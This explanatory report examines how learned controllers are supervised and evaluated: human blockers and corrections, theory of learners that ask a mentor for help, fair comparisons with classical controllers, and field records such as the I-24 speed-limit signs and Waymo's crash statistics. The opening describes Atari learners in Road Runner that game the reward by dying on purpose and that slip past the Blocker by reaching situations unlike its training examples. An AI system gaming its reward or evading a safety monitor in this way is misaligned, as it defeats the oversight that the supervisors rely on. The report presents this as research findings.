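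The method failed at first in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Learners can exploit this game by dying at the right moment, which lets them repeat the first level and collect more points than they would on the second. The Blocker prevented these deaths for about 16 million frames. Then the learner learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, a situation that probably looked too different from the Blocker's examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised learner.

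The team then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate to one per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without supervision.

The Blocker also has to stay on permanently. In a comparison without blocking, learners lost a large amount of reward for each catastrophe but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the network kept forgetting the danger. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

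The amount of human labour follows from a simple formula:

supervision time = (time per decision) × (decisions per attempted catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed as examples)

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. But once the learner had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 decisions. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year. Supervision therefore takes longer as the learner becomes safer, unless researchers can make it seek out dangers.

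Speed is another obstacle. At 0.8 seconds per decision, a person would need 38 seconds to judge one second of the hovering drone's flight, and nobody can slow down a real drone. The experiments also included only catastrophes that the right action could prevent at the last moment. If a car is going too fast to stop before a wall, braking at the last moment can't prevent the crash.

### Learning from corrections

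More recent systems also learn from the supervisor's corrections. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces this idea to the DAgger algorithm, in which an expert gives the right action for the states that the learner reaches. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include those states, because a good driver seldom has to recover from a bad position.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained an unmanned ground vehicle this way, without a reward function. At each takeover, the algorithm gives the human's action a value of 1 and the learner's overruled action −1. It then passes these values back to earlier actions, so the vehicle also learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. The human takes over less often as the vehicle's driving comes to resemble the human's. In real-world tests, the vehicle learned to drive within what the researchers call a practical training time. However,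 a learner whose only feedback is a person's approval cannot discover that the person's driving could be better.

*UniIntervene* (2026) combines human corrections with a reward and an automatic intervention agent. On five tasks with a real robot arm, it needed 57 percent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, a leading method that relies on a person to intervene, and its average success rate was 8.6 percent higher. The success rates came from only 20 trials per task, too few to reveal rare failures.

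All of these methods depend on the quality of the corrections, which is often poor. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, so at the low end they did little better than chance.

In the experiments of *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), letting the robot explore within safety limits often worked better than correcting it frequently. Under the paper's recommended routine, the operator guides the robot through the first three to five episodes, then leaves it alone until time runs out. The operator gives another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. According to the paper, people cannot follow this routine strictly.

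Late corrections are a particular problem on the road. If a driver waits to see whether the car will brake for a pedestrian, then brakes hard at the last moment, a policy that copies the recording learns to brake at the last moment too. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) warns that a policy trained only on what happens after a human takes over has little safety margin.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. Drivers sometimes took over too late or unnecessarily, so the researchers created alternatives by shifting each correction earlier in half-second steps and by varying the driving model's own plans. A second network scored these alternatives. If one scored clearly higher than the recorded driving in the six seconds before the takeover, the model learned from that alternative instead.

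The team tested the models in computer reconstructions of real traffic scenes. The original model succeeded 70.9 percent of the time, a model that copied the recorded human examples 75.3 percent, and a model trained on adjusted versions of those examples 81.6 percent, so most of the improvement came from the adjustments.

Several teams are trying to reduce the human's role further. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates corrections automatically from a single demonstration. In tests with a fixed starting position, it turns the corrections off once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten of them, because a mediocre demonstration could otherwise limit the robot's performance. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, and a person remains as a final safeguard.

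### What asking for help can guarantee

In these experiments somebody has to notice the danger. Theorists have studied the reverse arrangement, in which the learner decides when to ask.

Suppose a machine has two buttons. One earns a point at every step, and the other breaks the machine for good. A learner that doesn't know which is which can't find out safely by itself, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Someone who knows the machine can show the learner the right button by pressing it once.

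Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an algorithm. The learner has a finite list of possible worlds, each with a description of how its advisor behaves there. It picks a world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that world for a while. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action in every world still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act and learns from the result. It also removes worlds that have become too improbable.

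The advisor must never take an action that ruins the long-term outcome, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. A safe but mediocre advisor is therefore enough, and the learner can outperform it. Kosoy proved that the learner's average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, shrinks towards zero as the planning horizon grows. The number of requests for help grows with about the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many requests. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and the learner's list of possible worlds must include the real one.

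*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds. The agent considers the most probable worlds that together make up a share β of its belief, such as 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return among them. To decide whether to let the mentor act instead, it draws one world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. The mentor acts if the modeled mentor's return in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case return by more than a random margin.

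With probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. It assumes only that the agent considers both the real world and the mentor's actual policy among its possibilities, and that rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The guarantee holds even if the mentor is bad, but it is then a weak one.

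A second theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that the agent's models can detect:

probability that the agent causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) / w

Here w is the agent's initial belief in a world identical to the real one except that all reward stops once the event occurs. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to keep the probability to 1 percent. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, which is useful because designers can't list every possible accident. But the protection ends once the event has happened, so if the mentor crashes the machine once, the agent is no longer protected against crashes. The agent also requires far too much computation except for very simple sets of worlds.

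Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that without further assumptions a learner has to keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate. If it asks less and less often, in some cases it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, each with its own right answer. The learner never asks about most groups, so it has to guess, and the small risks of its wrong guesses add up.

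The result is much better if the mentor follows a fixed rule from a known and fairly simple family, such as "brake when the gap is below some distance". The learner then predicts the mentor's action from past answers. It asks the mentor if the current situation is too different from every past situation in which the mentor chose the predicted action, and it also asks occasionally at random. As the run gets longer, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the learner asks approach zero. This holds only if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

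Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to total reward, on a machine that nobody resets and that can suffer permanent damage. Leaving out constants, the number of requests in T steps is at most:

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

where n is how many numbers describe a situation. With one number, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 requests, or 3 percent. With the twelve numbers that describe the hovering drone, it is about 590,000, or 59 percent. Reducing the share to 10 percent would take 10²⁶ steps, far longer than the age of the universe at 48 decisions a second. An existing set of recordings could reduce the number of requests considerably. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is.

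### When the supervisor is the weak point

The theorems assume a mentor who always answers at once, but a safety driver may have nothing to do for hours and then have to react immediately. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, two of the researchers acted as supervisors, and they made labelling mistakes within a few hours even though the game ran slowly.

Lapses can also cancel out the learner's progress. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 kilometres and its driver misses one emergency in 20, so it has an accident every 20,000 kilometres. If the car improves and needs rescuing only once every 4,000 kilometres, but the driver pays less attention and misses one emergency in five, there is still an accident every 20,000 kilometres.

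The supervisor would not have to watch constantly if the learner could request a check when it needed one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the supervisor could take breaks while the learner is far from danger, or that the program could hold back a doubtful action until someone has checked it. But the program must then recognise every new danger, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem.

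A human also needs time to take over. During a one-second delay, a car travels 2.8 metres at 10 km/h but 28 metres at 100 km/h. The hovering drone can tip over in a quarter of a second. Engineers can use a safety filter for such fast dangers and leave slower decisions to the human, such as whether a route is suitable. A learner that requests help needs a safe way to wait. A car may be able to stop, and a drone can hover under its PID controller.

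A mentor may also not know which actions are safe. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never fly a dangerous sequence of manoeuvres may still not recognise one when a learner starts it. Their agent doesn't rely on the mentor to recognise danger, because the mentor only has to act and the agent's pessimism discourages it from trying anything new. This doesn't help if the mentor's own action is wrong. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if a job has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use a learner for it.

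*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. This works only if some situations are familiar enough to explore safely, and a drone in mid-air cannot safely do nothing.

Finally, a safety record from supervised operation reflects the learner and the supervisor together. In the example above, the car and driver have one accident every 20,000 kilometres, but the original car alone would have had one every 1,000. The car's owner also cannot compare the joint record directly with crash statistics for human drivers, who have nobody ready to correct them. The safety record of the X-62A, an experimental fighter jet that learned controllers have flown with safety pilots on board, is also a joint record.

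Counting interventions helps to separate the learner's skill from the supervisor's contribution, but a low count can mean that the learner is good or that the supervisor is inattentive. Unnecessary takeovers make the learner look worse than it is. Reconstructed traffic scenes, like those Ren and colleagues used, can show how the driving model behaves without intervention, if the simulated road users react as real ones would.

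## Have learned controllers matched existing ones in real use?

Showing that a learner does no worse than the baseline requires measuring both on the same task, so counting interventions is not enough. Such comparisons can easily favour the learner. For example, LeLaR's satellite controller was compared with a default controller that nobody had tuned for accuracy.

### Giving both controllers the same advantages

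Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, looked for this bias in studies of quadcopters that follow a path. Their classical controller used *geometric control*, which calculates the acceleration that would bring the drone back to its path, and then the tilt and thrust that would produce it. They found that earlier studies had often given the learner three advantages:

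- The learner trained on a precise score for the task, while somebody tuned the classical controller by hand until it seemed good enough.
- The learner often practised on moving paths. Engineers usually tuned the classical controller while the drone hovered, because a mistake is less likely to wreck it there.
- The learner often received the upcoming points on the path. The classical controller often lacked *feed-forward* terms, which use the same information to act before an error appears.

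Kunapuli and colleagues removed all three differences. A program tuned the geometric controller's eight gains to maximise the learner's reward on the same paths, and both controllers received the next ten points on the path. Each controller then made 1,000 simulated flights. A perfect average reward was 15.

On a drone with a fixed arm, the learned controller scored 13.62. The geometric controller scored 13.49 with hand-tuned gains and 13.79 with automatically tuned ones, so which controller scored higher depended on the tuning. When the learned controller wasn't given the upcoming path, its score fell to 11.56, a far larger change than the difference between the two methods.

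On an ordinary quadcopter, the learned controller outscored the geometric controller 14.2 to 13.4, and its typical position error was 11.9 centimetres against 15.8. These averages include the time each drone needed to recover from a displaced start, and the learned controller recovered faster. Once the drones had settled, the geometric controller's error fell to zero, while the learned controller kept a small constant error.

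The learner's speed mattered most when the drone with the arm had to catch a thrown ball. One version of the learner tracked the tip of the arm. Another tracked only the drone's centre of mass, as the geometric controller did, which makes it the fairer comparison:

| Time available | Learned, tracking arm tip | Learned, tracking centre | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
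| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The learned controller was much more sensitive than the geometric controller to errors in the simulator it had trained in. When the researchers added motor lag and motor limits missing from the original simulator, the learned controller's score on the ordinary quadcopter fell to 2.9, while the geometric controller still scored 12.7. After retraining with these effects, the learned controller scored 13.1 and was ahead again. All of these tests were in simulation, so they don't show how large the difference would be on a real drone.

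A flight test from January 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) replaced only a Crazyflie drone's position controller with a learned policy, leaving the drone's own PID loops to control its tilt and rotation. They trained the policy in simulation and flew it in figures of eight without further tuning. It followed the path with less delay and smaller errors than a conventional PID position loop, especially on fast flights. But a conventional PID loop is easier to outperform than a geometric controller with feed-forward terms and automatically tuned gains.

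### Speed-limit signs on Interstate 24

A learned policy has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, since 8 March 2024, to slow drivers before they reach the back of a queue. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 67 controllers, one for each set of signs, had made about 10 million decisions by April 2024. After a year the total was 70 million, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*.

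Every 30 seconds, each controller reads the speed and density of nearby traffic from radar sensors, along with the limit chosen for the next sign down the road. It then picks a limit between 30 and 70 mph. The team trained eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch and assumed that only 5 percent of drivers would obey the signs. All 67 real controllers use the resulting policy, which doesn't learn on the road. The team first ran it on live traffic data without letting it change the signs.

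Several safeguards constrain the speed limits the policy sets. A mask removes any choice that would make drivers slow by more than 10 mph between one sign and the next. Other safeguards correct limits that differ too much from the actual traffic speed or exceed the legal maximum. The last one removes a single high limit between two lower ones.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, evaluated the first six months of operation. Up to 98 percent of the policy's decisions passed through the guards unchanged, excluding signs on stretches with a lower legal maximum, which the training had not included. With the same exclusion, the share fell to 93 percent westbound and 86.5 percent eastbound at rush hour, when the signs are needed most. Across all 67 controllers, it was 81 percent westbound and 87 percent eastbound. A decision counts as unchanged even if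 the mask had already removed the policy's preferred choice.

The baseline was the rule-based program that had previously run the same signs, whose basic rule was to post a limit close to the current traffic speed. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned policy controlled the signs while the old program processed the same radar data in the background. The researchers measured traffic speeds in detail with roadside cameras and used them to reconstruct individual cars' journeys. A warning counted as correct if a sign showed 30 mph to a car that then had to drive slower than that before the next sign.

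The learned policy gave a correct warning 88.6 percent of the time and the old program 74.4 percent, so the learned policy missed fewer than half as many slowdowns. False alarms were about equally rare, at 1.6 and 1.7 percent of warnings. The learned policy took less than a minute on average to respond to unexpected congestion, and the old program took just over two.

This is a fairer test than most, because both programs had the same inputs and faced the same traffic. However, only the learned policy could influence that traffic, so the old program might have done better or worse on traffic that followed its own signs. The learned policy's success rate also depended on the measuring instrument, rising to 98 percent when the team used the coarse radar data instead of the cameras.

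### Did the learned signs prevent more crashes?

The crash data don't show whether the learned policy prevents more crashes than the old program did. The signs went live in June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues compared the year before with the year after. When the signs were showing a reduced speed limit, or would have been in the earlier year, crashes fell 14 percent, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. At other times they rose 12 percent, from 23.6 to 26.5. The paper's summary gives a reduction of 26 percent, apparently the sum of the two percentages.

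The monthly total hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3, although traffic grew by 6.6 percent. Crashes on two nearby highways rose by about 9 and 19 percent over the same period, which suggests the signs helped. But the learned policy ran for only about three and a half of the twelve months, and the analysis combines its results with those of the old program.

Separate figures for each phase appear in the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025). The table compares each phase with the average for the same months in earlier years:

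| Phase | Crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Fatal crashes | Westbound travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, June to September 2023 | 448 → 369 (−18%) | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 21.8 → 22.4 min |
| Rule-based support system, September 2023 to February 2024 | 827 → 822 (−1%) | 14 → 17 | 5 → 3 | 22.2 → 22.7 min |
| Learned policy, March to December 2024 | 1,528 → 1,283 (−16%) | 27 → 30 | 9 → 8 | 21.9 → 23.5 min |

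The learned policy's phase looks much better than the rule-based phase before it, but crashes had fallen by even more during the first three months, when no learned policy was in control. The phases also covered different seasons, and the changes in deaths and serious injuries are small enough to be due to chance. Travel times rose most under the learned policy, although heavier traffic may explain some of the increase.

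According to the report, the total cost of crashes rose by 14 percent, or $32 million, in the learned phase, mainly because of serious injuries. Its own figures do not support this explanation. At the report's estimate of about $1.25 million per serious injury, three more serious-injury crashes with one victim each would add less than $4 million.

Later publications have not separated the two controllers either. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (July 2026) repeats the combined results. Another evaluation of the corridor, summarised in the department's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026), found 18.1 percent fewer crashes after the speed-limit and lane-control signs went into use, but the average westbound journey grew from 26 to 32.5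 minutes.

The Tennessee department did not want to switch the system off for a controlled test, because drivers might have lost its benefits. Alternating the two controllers weekly would have kept the signs working, but at the 2024 crash rate, it would take nearly two years and about 2,800 crashes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent difference. Robotaxi makers face the same difficulty with rare events.

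### Cruise control that smooths traffic

An earlier trial on the same highway put learned controllers inside the cars. In dense traffic, one driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap and drives more steadily can absorb part of the wave, which saves fuel for the cars behind it.

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a traffic-smoothing controller in a simulator that replayed recorded drives on Interstate 24, with 24 simulated human drivers following the car it controlled. To guard against collisions, a simple rule made the car brake at 3 m/s², whatever the policy proposed, if a deliberately pessimistic calculation showed it would reach the vehicle ahead within six seconds. Another rule made it accelerate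 if the gap became too large.

In simulation, putting the controller in 4 percent of cars cut fuel use by more than 15 percent on drives with many stop-and-go waves. The researchers compared this with simulated human driving, which they had set up so that waves would grow at low speeds. The larger gaps between cars also reduced how much traffic the road could carry.

In November 2022, researchers tested learned controllers in 100 cars on the highway. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) calls this the largest field test of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic up to 2023. The trial lasted five days (Vanderbilt University, 2023). The organisers trained more than 150 drivers and sent them out on two fixed routes (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023).

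Preliminary results from Vanderbilt University suggested that one equipped car could influence up to 20 cars around it. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' account, gives energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars. This is weaker evidence than the warning test on the speed-limit signs. Traffic varies from day to day, and with only five days of data it is hard to separate that variation from the controllers' effect. The savings are also relative to human drivers, so a well-designed classical cruise controller might have saved as much.

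### A fighter jet with safety pilots

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US military uses to test flight software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reported in 2024 that learned controllers had flown it in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The tests included dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The controllers had learned in simulation. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

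This result concerns the safety constraint and doesn't show whether the learned controller performed at least as well as a baseline. The natural baseline is the human pilot in the other aircraft, but DARPA withheld the win rates.

Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, so a safe flight with one version is only indirect evidence about the next. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with the same software, the absence of any disengagements would only show, at 95 percent confidence, that disengagement is needed in no more than 13 percent of flights.

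### Balloons, factories, races and cooling systems

High-altitude balloons provided a clearer comparison. The company Loon used them to supply internet access, and each balloon had to stay near a fixed point by rising or sinking into winds blowing in a useful direction. In 2020, Marc Bellemare and colleagues described a controller that had learned to do this in simulation. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific Ocean, balloons with the learned controller stayed within 50 kilometres of their target 79 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Loon's previous algorithm. The controller did not learn during the flights. A bad choice usually makes a balloon drift away from its target, which interrupts coverage without destroying the balloon.

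In early 2022, Yokogawa, an industrial automation company, and the owner of a Japanese chemical plant let a learned controller run a distillation column for 35 days. Workers had been adjusting the valves by hand because existing automatic controls could not manage this part of the process. After almost a year of use, the companies reported 40 percent lower steam consumption than under manual control. They kept the same policy even after maintenance work had altered the plant. The 40 percent figure covers only one column and comes from companies with an interest in the product.

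Drone racing offers the most direct comparison between learned controllers and skilled people. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that Swift, a drone with a learned controller, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and recorded the fastest time. The team trained the controller in simulation, used data from real flights to correct the simulator, and did not update the controller during the races. But if Swift and its opponents were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. Eight of Swift's ten defeats involved a collision with a gate or the other drone, so a slower controller might still be preferable when keeping the drone intact matters more than winning.

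In all these cases, engineers trained the policy before it took control, but learners for cooling buildings have also been trained while in use. In 2022, Jerry Luo and colleagues at Google and DeepMind described experiments at two commercial sites, where a learner chose settings for the cooling equipment. It started from the sites' operating records, and the team regularly retrained it on new data. Compared with the existing control software, it used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Cooling suits this kind of learning because a building warms up slowly, which leaves time to return to the old controls, and a poor setting usually wastes only some electricity.

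## How much evidence shows that a learned driver is no worse than a human?

Cooling equipment uses electricity all day, so its owner can compare two controllers within weeks. Fatal crashes are too rare to compare drivers that quickly. Americans drove about 92 million miles for every road death in 2013, so even most dangerous drivers never kill anyone.

### A test for "no worse"

An ordinary statistical test looks for a difference between two drivers. If it finds none, they may be equally safe, or the test may have been too short. A *non-inferiority test* starts from the assumption that the new driver is worse by more than a chosen margin, and the data have to rule this out. The new driver passes if:

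upper confidence limit on its event rate < (1 + margin) × human event rate

The margin is the tolerance in the never-worse requirement. With a margin of zero, the new driver has to prove that it is better.

The calculation is simplest when nothing goes wrong during the test. If events happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives:

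n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

A driver with an event rate of r or higher would have at most a 5 percent chance of covering that distance without an event, so driving it without one gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below r.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applies this rule to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrives at a requirement of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement depends on which year's death rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles.

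A single death raises it sharply. The chance of at most one event is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 4.74. The table applies this to Kalra and Paddock's rates for human drivers:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no events | With one event | With two events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 435 million | 578 million |
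| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 6.2 million | 8.2 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 2.5 million | 3.3 million |

These distances are minimums, and a good driver can still fail the test by bad luck. A learned driver that kills half as often as humans has only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one exactly as safe as humans has a 5 percent chance. If the test allowed a death rate up to 10 percent above the human rate, a driver exactly as safe as humans would need about 60 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

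Counting injury crashes makes the test feasible, but they are an imperfect substitute for deaths. A learned driver could have fewer minor collisions than human drivers and still do worse in the rare situations that cause deaths.

### The record of a robotaxi fleet

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so its record does not depend on a safety driver's reactions. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, these taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

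| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles and compares Waymo's crash rates with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

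To build the benchmark, Waymo takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger vehicles. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

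In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that US regulators require from operators of automated cars. Until 2025 these included trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, so the researchers read every description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes met this standard, even counting the doubtful ones. Of the crashes that did, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

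They compared these with police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road in the same urban areas. Rates are again per million miles, and a ratio below 1 favours Waymo:

| Crash type | Waymo | Humans | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a known injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
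| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The upper end of the interval decides a non-inferiority test. For crashes overall, Waymo would pass even with a margin of zero. For crashes in which it is hit from behind, it would need a margin of just over 3 percent. For cyclists, it would fail under any sensible margin, because three crashes are too few to rule out a rate more than three times the human one. Waymo's longer record is more informative about cyclists, with 9 crashes that injured a cyclist compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark.

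The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, based on two crashes.

### How much depends on the human benchmark

For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues' benchmark for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. Waymo's benchmark is higher partly because it concentrates on the busy streets where its taxis drive and adds unreported crashes. Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 for its taxis in the city, which is about a tenth of its own benchmark. That rate is also about half of Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, although those two figures cover different years.

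Human crash rates also vary by time of day, peaking between midnight and 4 a.m. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusted the human benchmark for this when evaluating 127 million miles driven by Waymo's taxis. The taxis drove disproportionately at dangerous times and places, so the adjustment raised the benchmark. They had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the adjusted benchmark, with an interval of 77 to 88 percent.

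Another mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human benchmark should also be crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo puts the national figures for 2022 at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

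The same distinction affects the test for deaths. Teoh and colleagues' data imply that human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, whether or not they caused it. At that rate, the zero-event rule requires only 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo has driven twice that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The company says it still has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately.

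### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an unoccupied taxi. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all US operators. In comparable crashes, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving a driverless car and 66 percent of those involving a human driver. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Since crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that caused an injury, empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction.

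A second objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol played a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. Excluding all of those crashes from the benchmark, but keeping all the miles, would cut the death rate by at most 53.5 percent. A learned driver would then need about 590 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data allow a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than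 for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo collaborated on that study with the insurer Swiss Re.

The operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify them and compared the results with the recorded points of impact. In 26 crashes the impact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, apparently because it relied on the operator's account. Jang therefore used the impact points to study who hit whom. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. If they brake more abruptly than people do, they may provoke some of the collisions in which they are hit. Both comparisons above still include those collisions in Waymo's crash counts.

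This evidence is of little use for judging other companies. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors release little or nothing, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### What the record is a record of

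A crash rate measures the safety of the whole service, which includes the sensors, maps, hand-written rules, remote staff and the company's choice of where to drive. A Waymo car in a confusing situation can request information from a remote employee, and Waymo says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. If Waymo halved its remote staff, the old crash rate might no longer apply, even if the software stayed the same.

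In 2022, Yiren Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a driving policy in simulation both to imitate human drivers and to earn a reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the hardest test situations, it failed over a third less often than a policy trained by imitation alone. In December 2025, Waymo described reinforcement learning in simulation as part of how it trains its current driver, but it is only one part, and the crash counts cannot show how much of the improvement over humans comes from it. The counts are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning as a method, though they are good evidence that a service containing learned parts can be safer than the average driver.

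### Old miles and new software

Waymo has changed its software many times over those 271.3 million miles. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that past miles are certain to be relevant only if nothing changes. An update that fixes one fault can introduce another, and the old miles contain no evidence about the new fault.

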